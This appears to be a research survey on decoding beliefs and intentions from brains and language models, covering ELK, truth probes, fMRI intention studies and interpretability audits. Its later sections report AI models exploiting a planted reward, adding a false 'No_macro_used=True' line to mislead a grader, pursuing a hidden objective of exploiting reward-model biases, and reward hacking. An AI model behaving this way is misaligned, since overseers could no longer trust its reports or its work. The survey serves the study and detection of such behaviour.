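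The system guards a diamond. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it, so a person watching the video would see nothing wrong. The predictor's internal states may still contain the information that the diamond is gone, because forecasting the video requires modeling what happens in the room.

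The researchers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to take the predictor's internal states and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the correct answers for training, using cases simple enough for them to understand. Training could produce either of two reporters:

- **The direct translator** finds what the predictor's states imply about the diamond and reports it.
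- **The human simulator** works out what a person watching the video would conclude and reports that.

The direct translator and the human simulator both give the right answer in every training case, because people judged those cases correctly. When the thief has tampered with the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. Adding harder cases to the training data helps only up to the point where people can no longer tell what happened.

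The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions. One idea was to reward a reporter whose answers change when the predictor's internal states change, since a human simulator needs only the video. The center's *ELK prize results* counters that a human simulator could use those states as random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible after watching the video. Its answers would then vary without becoming more informative.

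This worst-case argument shows that a training method could produce a bad reporter, not that it usually would. Simulating a human observer might be more complicated than translating directly, in which case training might well favour direct translation. Still, the probes that learned Alice's opinion are a small example of the same failure, and Farquhar and colleagues expect that later methods will still fail to distinguish what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would believe.

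### Four standards for a belief

Neither correct labels nor consistency is enough, so Herrmann and Levinstein combine four standards. The table gives a simple example of passing and failing each one.

| Standard | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A decoder classifies well-known facts correctly | A decoder does no better than guessing on them |
| Coherence | "Paris is in France and Proust was French" gets the same score with its halves reversed | "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" both count as true |
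| Uniformity | One method works for cities, numbers and people | A method works for numbers but not for cities |
| Use | After a change from true to false in the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry", the model recommends a newspaper for the rain | The same change affects the decoder's score but not the advice |

Because beliefs can be false, Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only on questions that we expect a capable model to get right. They compare this to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. We would start by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, but not about monetary policy. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the model's training data, but chose accuracy because it is hard to say which mistakes would be reasonable for a model trained on much of the internet, and because true beliefs better explain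 why a model succeeds at its tasks.

Coherence can be tested even on questions whose answers nobody knows. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model that believes it is even should not also believe it is odd. Uniformity, which means that a model keeps track of truth in the same way across subjects, is partly for our convenience. A model that used a different way for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but we could not read them on a subject for which we had no labels.

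Use is the hardest to test because a belief has no fixed effect on what a model does. The effect depends on the model's other goals, since true beliefs help an honest model inform people and a dishonest one deceive them. By contrast, a model that represents "people" as plural should write "are" after it and not "is", so researchers know what to look for when they change that representation.

To explain why it matters whether a model uses the information a probe finds, Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. His nephew can make accurate forecasts by reversing everything he says. Those forecasts contain information from the uncle, but he doesn't believe them, and he buys shares according to his own predictions. A probe's answers can likewise be accurate even if the model neither believes them nor acts on them.

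Marks and Tegmark's direction seems to come closest to meeting all four standards. It is accurate, works across several subjects and affects the model's judgments. But they tested its use mainly by asking models whether statements were true, which is only one use of beliefs. The results of Poulis and colleagues also suggest that uniformity does not hold beyond fairly simple facts. Lie detectors for language models depend on similar readings, and Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

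### Knowledge that a model does not express

Some researchers have asked a narrower question, which is whether a model's activations contain correct answers that it fails to give. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks possible answers. Take every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question, and give each answer a score by some method. Then

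K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

K resembles AUROC, but is calculated over the answers to a single question. It depends on the scoring method, so it can be used to compare methods. An external method can use only the probabilities that the model gives to its outputs, while an internal method can also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a clearly higher K, averaged over many facts, than every external method.

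One test question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Each of the two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") was paired with each of four wrong ones, giving eight pairs. The model, Gemma 2 9B, was far more likely to write "BMW" than either correct answer, and ranking the answers by that likelihood got three pairs right. Asking the model whether each answer was true got five right, and a linear probe on its activations got all eight.

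Gekhman and colleagues repeated this with about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models and added the correct answer if it was not among them. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external method. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

For about 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts. Some of these cases will be luck, since random scores would put the correct answer first about 2% of the time on a question with fifty different wrong answers. Choosing the candidate answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, and accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

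The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it was trained on labelled answers to other questions and the external methods were not. A classifier trained on the output probabilities might close part of the gap. The definition is also less demanding than the ordinary idea of knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues point out that someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France should probably also know that it is in France, and they acknowledge that they did not test for such related facts. Dennett would have insisted on such a test, as he did for the man with an imaginary brother in Cleveland. If a model never gives an answer, it is also not clear that it uses the information the way a belief requires. It may be safer to say that the activations contain more information about the right answer than the model's output does.

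A 2026 experiment found a much larger gap between what a probe could read and what a model did. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B 3,369 questions, about a third of which had no definite answer because they were subjective, hypothetical or about the future. A linear probe could distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4% by the 15th of the model's 32 layers. Yet the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions, compared with about 27% of the answerable ones, so its refusals were almost unrelated to whether a question could be answered.

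One explanation is that training taught the model to give any answer rather than none, even if its activations distinguished unanswerable questions. But the probe may have detected differences in style rather than anything like a recognition that a question has no answer. The answerable questions came from existing quizzes, while people wrote or collected the others specifically because they were unanswerable, so the two groups probably differ in style. A classifier that saw only the wording might do nearly as well. The researchers also did not test whether changing the activations would make the model decline more often. A small language model judged which responses counted as refusals, and the researchers checked only 15 of its decisions by hand, so the refusal figures are less certain than they look.

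### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

Smolin and Wilder infer a model's degree of belief from its answers and choices, without using its activations. They used three kinds of question: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. They gave a model 16 prompts for each of 500 cases of each kind. The model had to give a probability in response to some prompts and make a decision, such as whether to vote a player out, in response to others.

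If z is the degree of belief, the probability that the model takes an action is given by

log(P / (1 − P)) = α + β · log(z / (1 − z))

α and β are fitted separately for each prompt. A large β means that the model switches sharply from not acting to acting as its belief gets stronger, and α determines where it switches. With β = 5 and α = 3.47, for example, it acts 3% of the time when z is 0.2, half the time when z is one third and 97% of the time when z is 0.5. The formula is kept simple because, if it could take any shape, a single number could be made to fit almost any behaviour, much as a rock can be interpreted as performing any computation if the mapping is unrestricted.

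The researchers then inferred z from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions correctly ordered between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases. They remained accurate for subjects and kinds of decision that the researchers had not used to fit the formula. Weaker models were much less predictable.

Weaker models also changed their decisions when the same choice was described differently. One prompt told a model to act if the probability was above a third. Another offered a bet that would win two points if the event happened and lose one if it didn't, which is also worth taking when the probability is above a third. Weaker models often needed more confidence before they would bet. The strongest model the researchers examined in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra, behaved nearly the same in both cases. For the best models, asking for a probability gave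 over 90% of the predictive power of the full method.

This approach has a large advantage over truth probes because it doesn't require anyone to know the right answers, so it can measure false beliefs and beliefs about disputed questions. But the models in these experiments had no reason to hide anything, and a model that consistently pretended to think a player was innocent would appear to believe it. The method would also miss any information in the activations that never affects behaviour, such as the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues measured.

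The two approaches could be more useful together. Smolin and Wilder suggest that studies of behaviour can specify what researchers should look for inside a model. For example, researchers could identify questions on which a model holds a false belief, judging by its answers and choices across many prompts. On those questions, a probe that detects truth should match the facts, while one that detects belief should match the model's mistaken view. Most existing probes have been trained on statements where the model's beliefs are correct, so their accuracy doesn't show whether they detect truth or belief.

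## Reading intentions from the human brain

Researchers can train a decoder for beliefs on statements whose truth anyone can look up, but there is nowhere to look up what a person intends. They usually record someone's brain activity, wait to see what the person does, and label the recording by that action. Other things besides intentions also precede actions, so a decoder trained this way may detect one of those instead.

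### What would count as an intention

*Intention Concepts and Brain-Machine Interfacing* (Thinnes-Elker, Iljina and colleagues, 2012) starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between intentions and desires. Both motivate people, but intentions are "conduct-controlling", while desires are "merely potential influencers of action". Bratman also distinguished intentions to act now from intentions to act later, which the philosopher Alfred Mele calls proximal and distal intentions.

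| State | Example | Has the person settled on acting? |
|---|---|---|
| Urge | Feeling driven to scratch a mosquito bite | No, she may decide to leave it alone |
| Preparation | Tensing at the start of a race | Not necessarily, since she may still pull out |
| Distant intention | Planning in January to visit Boston in April | Yes, but for later |
| Near intention | Taking the turning for the airport | Yes, for now |
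| Conditional intention | Planning to start a letter on returning from lunch | Yes, once the condition is met |

An intention to do something in the distant future is especially hard to record. The woman who plans to visit Boston still intends to go while she is asleep in February, when probably nothing in her brain activity concerns Boston. A scan could at best detect the plan while she was thinking about it, and researchers would then have to distinguish it from a daydream about Boston.

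Kalis (2019), in *No Intentions in the Brain*, doubts that an intention is a brain state. She builds on a 2014 review by Uithol and colleagues, who found that activity in the brain areas associated with controlling action keeps changing with the circumstances. They could not identify one stable state that guides an action from beginning to end. Kalis does not conclude that people lack intentions. In her view, to say that someone intends to learn Chinese is to say what that person has committed to, and the commitment shows in a pattern spread over time and place. This seems plausible for learning Chinese, but a scanner is more likely to be able to detect a plan that someone makes in secret and carries out ten seconds later.

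### A secret choice between adding and subtracting

Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007), in *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, tested whether brain activity can reveal a person's intentions, using eight volunteers in an fMRI scanner. Each volunteer secretly chose to add or subtract two numbers that had not yet appeared, and kept the choice in mind for 2.7 to 10.8 seconds. The numbers then appeared, followed by four possible answers, including the sum and the difference. The answer each volunteer picked showed whether they had chosen to add or subtract.

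The researchers analyzed patterns of activity during the wait in part of the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, and identified the choice 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The volunteers could not have been preparing a particular finger movement, because the answers appeared in random positions. But 71% was the best result from a search across many brain locations, so it is probably somewhat too high.

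It is also unclear whether the decoder detected a commitment. Volunteers may have silently repeated "add" or "subtract" while they waited. Since everyone intended to do one or the other, the experiment could not show whether the decoder can distinguish someone who intends to add from someone who is merely thinking about adding. Once the volunteers began to calculate, their choice could no longer be decoded from the same region, but it could be decoded from another region further back. This fits Uithol and colleagues' claim that no single state lasts from plan to action.

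### Predicting a choice before the person reports making it

Haynes's group then looked for signs of a choice before the person was aware of making one. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008), volunteers watched a stream of letters and pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. Afterwards they reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. The researchers tested 36 people beforehand, scanned 14 who naturally pressed the two buttons about equally often, and analysed the data from 12.

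On nearly 90% of trials, the volunteers reported deciding within the second before they pressed a button. Yet activity at the very front of the brain and in part of the parietal cortex predicted their choice of button seven seconds ahead. Because fMRI signals lag behind the brain activity they measure, that activity may have occurred up to ten seconds ahead. The predictions were only about 6 to 10 percentage points better than chance, according to Brass, Furstenberg and Mele in *Why neuroscience does not disprove free will*.

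Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the experiment with a stronger scanner, imaging only the front of the brain in one-millimetre cubes. They scanned 12 people and analysed data from 11. Their decoder beat chance from about 7.5 seconds before the reported decision, and its accuracy peaked at 57% just before the decision. In questionnaires, none of the volunteers reported thinking about the decisions between presses.

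People are not very accurate at timing their own decisions. In experiments that Brass and colleagues review, a tone played shortly after a movement led people to report that they had decided later. But those shifts were small, and such errors could hardly explain a seven-second gap.

### A decision or a leaning

An accuracy of 60% could arise in several ways. The brain might settle the choice early on one trial in five, with the decoder performing at chance on the other four, since 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%. It might lean slightly towards one button on every trial. Or it might settle every choice seconds ahead, but in a pattern of activity that the scanner is too crude to measure clearly.

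Marcel Brass, who helped conceive the 2008 experiment, and his colleagues think the decoder detected a leaning. They cite a later study that predicted choices about as well using only people's earlier button presses. In Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Should Set a High Bar for Evidence against Free Will*, Schurger, Roskies and Maoz also argue that 60% accuracy may reflect a tendency, and that anything short of nearly perfect prediction may be ambiguous.

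Bode and colleagues had anticipated the worry about earlier presses and checked whether each volunteer's sequence of left and right presses was random. They found a clear departure from randomness in only one of 110 scanning runs, but they acknowledge that the test had limited value because each run contained only about 11 presses. A slight habit would be enough to produce 57% accuracy. Their own explanation also implies that the signal is not yet a decision. They suggest that brain activity drifts slowly towards one of two patterns, and that the person decides when the pattern becomes stable enough.

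A better test would be to tell people what the decoder predicts and see whether they can still do something else. The press release on the 2008 experiment, carried by the news service idw, said that nobody yet knew whether people could reverse a decision prepared in this way. Haynes's *Decoding and predicting intentions* (2011) proposed giving people such predictions in real time. In 2016, Schultze-Kraft, Haynes and colleagues ran a related experiment in which a computer monitored volunteers' EEG for signs that they were about to move, then showed a stop signal. Volunteers could cancel the movement until about 200 milliseconds before it began. However, that experiment concerned when people moved, not which of two buttons they would choose seconds later.

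The choices were also unusually arbitrary. Marques (2015), in *Different kinds of decisions and an experiment on unconscious generation*, compares them to choosing which key to press when a computer displays "press any key to continue". Nobody has a reason to prefer one key, so it would not be surprising if something unconscious determined the choice. A 2013 experiment by Soon and colleagues extended the result to choices between tasks, but those choices were still arbitrary.

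Brass and colleagues add that when the volunteers accepted the instructions, they had already formed a conditional intention to press a button once the urge came. This conscious commitment explains why they pressed anything at all. A decoder that compares left presses with right ones would not detect this intention, because it was the same in both cases.

### The accumulating-noise model

The debate about early decisions began with a 1983 EEG study by Benjamin Libet and colleagues. They asked people to flex a wrist whenever they liked and to note the position of a spot moving round a clock when they first felt the wish to move. On average, people reported feeling the wish about 200 milliseconds before the movement, but a slow change in voltage, called the readiness potential, had begun a few hundred milliseconds before the reported time. Libet concluded that the brain starts to act before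 the person is aware of deciding. His participants usually described what they felt as "wanting" or an "urge", as Kalis points out, so it is not clear that they were timing an intention.

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, offered a different explanation of the build-up. In their model, a level of activity x changes at every small step of time:

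new x = x + I − kx + cξ

I is a constant push that comes from having agreed to move at some point, kx is a leak that removes a fixed fraction of the activity, and cξ is random noise that averages to zero. The person moves when x reaches a threshold. Suppose I is 0.01, k is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.3. Without noise, x would stop rising at 0.2, where the leak (0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01) cancels the push, so x needs noise to reach the threshold.

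To see a readiness potential, researchers line up many recordings by the moment of movement and average them. In the model, every recording ends with x reaching the threshold, so x must have risen shortly beforehand. The average therefore shows a smooth climb, even if the decision was not made until the end. For this reason, Schurger, Hu and colleagues question in *What is the readiness potential?* (2021) whether it makes sense to compare the "onset" of the climb with the time of a conscious wish.

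Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene chose the model's settings to match how long people waited before moving. The same settings reproduced the shape of the readiness potential almost exactly (r² = 0.96). They also tested a new prediction by playing clicks at random moments and asking people to press a button as soon as they heard one. If activity is always drifting, people should respond faster when it is near the threshold. On the trials with the fastest responses, the voltage was indeed more negative in the half second before the click, as it is before a voluntary movement. People could not have been preparing to respond during that time, because the clicks were unpredictable.

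Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, reply that nobody has measured the noise directly. They describe a model in which chance sets the starting level and the rate of climb at the beginning of each trial. There is no noise after that, so the time of the movement is fixed from the start. The model gives a similar readiness potential and also predicts faster responses to clicks when the level is high.

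Bogler and colleagues also calculate that the constant push contributes far more to reaching the threshold than the noise, which adds up to about zero on average. This doesn't show that the noise is unimportant, because noise that averages zero will add up to about zero over many trials however much it matters on each one. In Schurger's model, noise is the only reason someone waits four seconds on one trial and twelve on another. Their objection to how people describe the model is stronger. More than half of the simulated movements happen within five seconds, while the push is still raising the activity, so the brain is often not in a state where activity hovers near the threshold until a random nudge carries it over.

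Both models fit the data, so the readiness potential is poor evidence for an early decision, but the noise model's fit doesn't prove that the decision comes late. Schurger's model also doesn't explain what Soon and colleagues detected, because it covers when people move, not which button they press.

### Implants that decode attempted movements

Surgeons usually place a brain implant's electrodes in the motor cortex, which often keeps working after an injury has cut its connection to the muscles. Researchers ask the person to attempt a particular movement at a known moment and train a decoder on the resulting brain activity. The decoder's output can then move a cursor, a robotic arm or a wheelchair, and the person can tell researchers when the decoder is wrong.

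Once the person can see the cursor, the decoder does not have to be very accurate, because the person can correct its errors. If the cursor drifts left, the person steers right. In 2012, Gilja and colleagues used such corrections to retrain a decoder for monkeys. They assumed that the animal always meant to move the cursor straight towards the target, wherever the cursor had gone, and the monkeys' control improved greatly.

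Several teams have since decoded text from attempted movements:

- In 2021, Willett and colleagues asked a man with a paralysed hand to attempt handwriting. Their decoder produced 90 characters a minute, about 94% of them correct before any automatic correction.
- In 2024, Card and colleagues decoded attempted speech in a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the system got 97.5% of words right. In conversation, he could mark whether each sentence was what he had meant.
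- In 2025, Jude and colleagues decoded attempted typing on an imaginary keyboard. One of their two participants reached 110 characters a minute, with 1.6% of the words wrong after a language model had corrected the text.

These results are far better than 60%, but the task is much easier. The participants were repeatedly trying to perform familiar movements, and the electrodes were close to cells that help control those movements. The decoders were therefore detecting intentions that people were already acting on. Aflalo and colleagues came closer to decoding a plan in 2015, when they recorded from the posterior parietal cortex of a paralysed man and decoded both the goals and the paths of reaches he imagined.

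Thinnes-Elker and colleagues argue that devices that read goals and plans will need philosophers' distinctions between present and future intentions, and between urges and intentions. A wheelchair should not turn right today just because its user intends to turn right next Wednesday. Someone with a robotic arm may feel an urge to punch a rude acquaintance without intending to. Letting the user correct the device's mistakes helps less in this case, because a punch can't be undone.

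Correction also depends on cooperation. A user's corrections are good evidence of what the user meant because the user wants the device to work, which a suspect under interrogation would not. Users may also adapt to the decoder. Some systems have people imagine moving their tongue or leg to steer a robotic arm, and a person can become good at this without the decoder ever detecting an intention to move the arm.

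### Following commands without moving

Some patients with severe brain injuries sleep, wake and open their eyes but never respond to anyone, a condition doctors call a vegetative state. In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman who had been in this state for five months after a road accident. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, walking through the rooms of her house, for 30 seconds at a time. Imagining tennis activated an area involved in planning movements, and imagining the house activated areas involved in finding one's way. Healthy volunteers showed the same patterns.

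Owen and colleagues concluded that the patient had understood the instructions and decided to follow them. Doctors normally judge whether a patient has followed a command by looking for a movement. Imagining tennis on request is also an action, and the researchers used the scan to detect it. Their argument therefore does not require a decoder that can recognise an intention.

Critics replied that the word "tennis" might trigger such activity automatically. But the activity lasted until the researchers told her to rest, whereas an automatic response to a word would probably fade within seconds. In 2010, Monti and colleagues found stronger evidence when they scanned 54 patients. Five produced the right activity on request, including four whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative. The researchers asked one patient six yes-or-no questions, such as whether his father's name was Alexander. They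 told him to imagine tennis for one answer and moving around familiar places for the other. The cue was the neutral word "answer", so it could not have triggered the right kind of imagery. He got five right, and the scan showed too little activity to interpret on the sixth. Someone guessing would get five out of five about 3% of the time.

In 2024, Bodien and colleagues reported on 353 patients tested at six centres with fMRI, EEG or both. Of the 241 who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) followed them in the scanner or on EEG. Some of these may be false positives. In a 2011 study, three of 16 vegetative patients appeared to follow commands on EEG, but when Goldfine and colleagues reanalysed the recordings with different statistical assumptions, they no longer found evidence of this. Even a genuine positive shows only that a patient can understand a simple instruction and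 keep to it for a while, not that the patient could weigh up a decision about treatment.

A negative result is much weaker evidence. Bodien and colleagues also tested 112 patients who could follow commands at the bedside, and the scans and EEG detected this in only 43 of them (38%). Suppose doctors think there is a 40% chance that an unresponsive patient can follow commands. If the test detects 38% of those who can and never wrongly flags the others, a negative result lowers the chance only to about 29%. The patient may have been asleep or in pain, may be deaf or unable to understand speech, may have forgotten the instruction halfway through, or may have understood it and chosen not to follow it.

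## Reading intentions and goals from language models

When patients imagine tennis on request, they show that they intended to follow the instruction. Language models also follow instructions, but they write fluently about their aims whether or not they have any. AI researchers therefore need a definition of intention that they can test without relying on the model's descriptions of its aims.

### A definition that can be tested

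Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, propose roughly that a person intends an outcome of their action if they would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, adapted this idea to AI systems. In their version, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be at least as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed whatever the agent did.

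In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose Bob values the payout at 10 and the trouble and risk of the fire at −4, and doesn't care about the car.

| What is guaranteed anyway | Value of burning | Value of not burning | Did Bob intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0 | |
| The payout | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| The loss of the car | 6 | 0 | No |

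If U is the expected value to the agent, a is the action taken and a′ is an alternative, the agent intends the outcomes in a set Y when

U(a) ≤ U(a′, with Y fixed as a would have left it)

and no smaller set would do. The definition needs sets because people can have several reasons for an act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are about to have lunch, and wants both of them dead. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and the other way round. Testing one death at a time would imply that he intended neither, but he has no reason to plant the bomb if both deaths are guaranteed. Requiring the smallest such set keeps out side effects, such as damage to the table.

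Whether someone intends a result can depend on which alternatives we consider. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If we compare the job with not working, he intends both results, but if we compare it with another job at the same pay, he intends only to impress her.

This definition concerns the reasons for an act, not the plans for the future discussed in the previous section. It also leaves out foreseen side effects, which the law sometimes treats as intended. Someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money has murdered the passengers, even if killing them was not the aim. An AI system that wrecks a database as a side effect of finishing a task does as much damage as one that wrecks it on purpose.

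### Applying the test to GPT-4

What someone intends depends on what they believe. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who is the uncle. He did not intend that death, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle. Nobody can yet read a model's full set of beliefs, so Ward and colleagues also propose a version of the test that uses only behaviour, in which researchers guarantee the outcome and see whether the system acts differently. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always does what is best for it and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

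The test can expose a goal that differs from the one the designers intended. Researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they later put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the right. The goal of getting the coin therefore doesn't fully explain why the agent ran to the right in training.

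Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4, a 2023 model. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. This is some evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

The test gave a stranger result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but it refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions so that the user would know how to make explosives.

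Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the French text was about until the user named C-4. Or it may have recognised the explosive from the start, and the new sentence shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. If a decoder showed that GPT-4's activations already represented explosives before the user mentioned C-4 in English, the first explanation would be much less likely.

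### Planning a rhyme

The best evidence that a model prepares a later action comes from a small task, writing a rhyming couplet. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude Haiku 3.5 represented possible rhymes such as "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before it had written any of the second. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the analysis on Claude Opus 4.6 with their natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into written descriptions. This was the experiment that replaced the rabbit with a mouse.

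They made that change at a single token, the line break after "grab it". In the description of that token, they also replaced "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". In one case, the second line changed from "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" to "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The adjective changed along with the last word, as we would expect if the model were building the line around a chosen ending.

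The edit often failed, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may be lost when translated into words and back. Even so, a state that arises before an action, and changes the action when researchers change it, meets much of what we require of an intention. But this state lasts for about half a dozen words, and we can learn little from it about whether models keep goals through a long task.

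### A reward the model did not mention

A second experiment with Opus 4.6 comes closer to testing the model's reasons. A user asked for a random odd number, but the instructions at the start of the conversation included a line of code that rewarded even numbers. Opus always gave an odd number without that line, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The written descriptions of its activations referred to the reward, to a suspicion that this was an alignment test, and to both odd and even answers, but gave no sign that Opus had settled on either.

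Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited these descriptions, replacing the reward for even numbers with a penalty. They converted the edit back into activations and applied it at the last character of the line of code. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did when they added a random direction of the same kind, and it still always answered with a number.

In this experiment, the researchers changed only whether even numbers were good or bad to give, so the edit didn't simply make even numbers more likely, as the edit in the poetry experiment might have done with the word "mouse". The result suggests that Opus chose even numbers because it represented them as rewarded. It does not show that Opus wanted reward for its own sake, because the code appeared where a developer's instructions normally go, and Opus might have taken it as a sign of what the developer wanted. Opus's behaviour on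 this prompt was also brittle.

Activations can also provide evidence against bad intent. In a test before the release of Opus 4.6, researchers asked it to solve a sum with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. Descriptions of its activations referred to deception only at the token where Opus gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Opus had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate method that traces causes through the model supported this, showing that Opus had worked out the sum before using the tool and that its own result outweighed the tool's. Without this second method, I would put less weight on when the references to deception appeared, because these descriptions often leave things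 out.

Claude Mythos Preview produced a more suspicious example during training. It had to complete a task without macros, but it used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. The descriptions characterized this line as a way to mislead the grader. The false line is suspicious by itself, but it could have been a careless leftover, and the descriptions make that explanation less likely.

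### Auditing a model for a planted goal

A goal that shapes many different answers is harder to find than a plan for one line of verse. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams of auditors to find it. The objective was to give answers that exploited biases in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training.

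Researchers who train a goal like this into a model have to check that it has learned the goal and not just a collection of habits. Anthropic researchers trained a separate version of the model to exploit 46 biases and held back five others for testing. They wrote 100 prompts for each of ten biases, the five held back and five of the trained ones, and had another language model judge whether the answers exploited the bias. A model that had learned only habits should exploit only the biases it was trained to exploit, while a model whose goal is to score well with reward models should also exploit held-back biases that it has learned about.

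Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later had AI auditing agents investigate Marks and colleagues' model. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations found the root cause of its behaviour more often than agents with other tools. Unlike earlier auditing agents, they could do this without seeing the data that had produced the behaviour.

These audits show that activations can provide useful clues to a planted goal, but a real audit is harder. The investigators may not know whether there is anything to find, and they can't check their conclusions against a known answer. A goal planted recently through training on a narrow subject may also leave clearer traces than one that develops gradually.

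There is also a problem with interpreting what auditors find. A model that has learned a great deal about reward models will probably represent them often, whether or not it wants to exploit them. References to reward models in its activations are a good reason to test its behaviour, but they are only weak evidence of what it wants. (A model trained to deny its goal, like the one in the opening example, raises the further question of whether a decoder can detect the lie.)

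### Predicting the next action

People who run AI agents want a warning before an agent does something harmful. The warning has to come from an internal state that precedes the action and distinguishes cases where the agent will act from similar cases where it won't. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, 2026) tested three kinds of reading against this standard, and none provided a reliable warning.

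- **A direction between two versions of a model.** They compared activations from a fine-tuned version of a Qwen coding model with those from the original. The resulting direction told the two versions apart perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. But it never crossed its alarm threshold in 143 contexts recorded just before the model's turn, or in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe response that the researchers had begun for it.
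- **Probes on unsafe beginnings.** They began unsafe responses for a Llama model and probed the last token before it took over. The activations revealed the subject area of the prompt almost perfectly (0.999). The best probe for what the model would do next had an AUROC of 0.801, and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the commonest outcome. Training on one subject area and testing on another brought no benefit in five of six combinations.
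- **Emotion directions.** In a blackmail scenario, they measured directions in a Gemma model that correspond to emotions. The readings made sense as descriptions of the scene. But when two versions of the scenario began with the same text, the readings could not tell them apart until the texts diverged. Adding the emotion directions did change the model's behaviour, but so did unrelated directions for cats, weather, sports and geography, which weakened the case that the emotions were responsible.

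The Llama result seems the most informative to me. Its AUROC of 0.801 is less impressive when compared with how well the subject area alone predicts the behaviour. Some subjects probably lead to unsafe behaviour more often than others, so a probe can appear to predict an action when it has only detected the subject. We would expect such a probe to fail to transfer between subjects, as happened here.

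A model's activations depend only on the text so far, so when two texts began identically in the Gemma test, the activations had to be the same until the texts differed. If the later text determines what the model does, no earlier reading of the activations can predict it. Models also usually choose each token partly at random, so an action may not be settled until shortly before it happens. A weak prediction may reflect a leaning rather than a decision, as with the button presses that scanners predicted seven seconds ahead.

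Fomin and colleagues tested three methods on three models and limit their conclusions to those cases, so these results do not show that every probe fails. Work on reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the intended task, is more encouraging.

### Signs of reward hacking

A coding agent can reward-hack by writing a program that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) cites *Monitoring and discovering reward hacking with internal representations during LLM evaluations* (Bergen and colleagues, also at Goodfire, 2026) as evidence that models represent reward hacking clearly enough for probes to detect it. The cited paper's title refers to detecting hacks during evaluations, which is easier than predicting them because the agent may already have read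 the test file or started writing the cheat.

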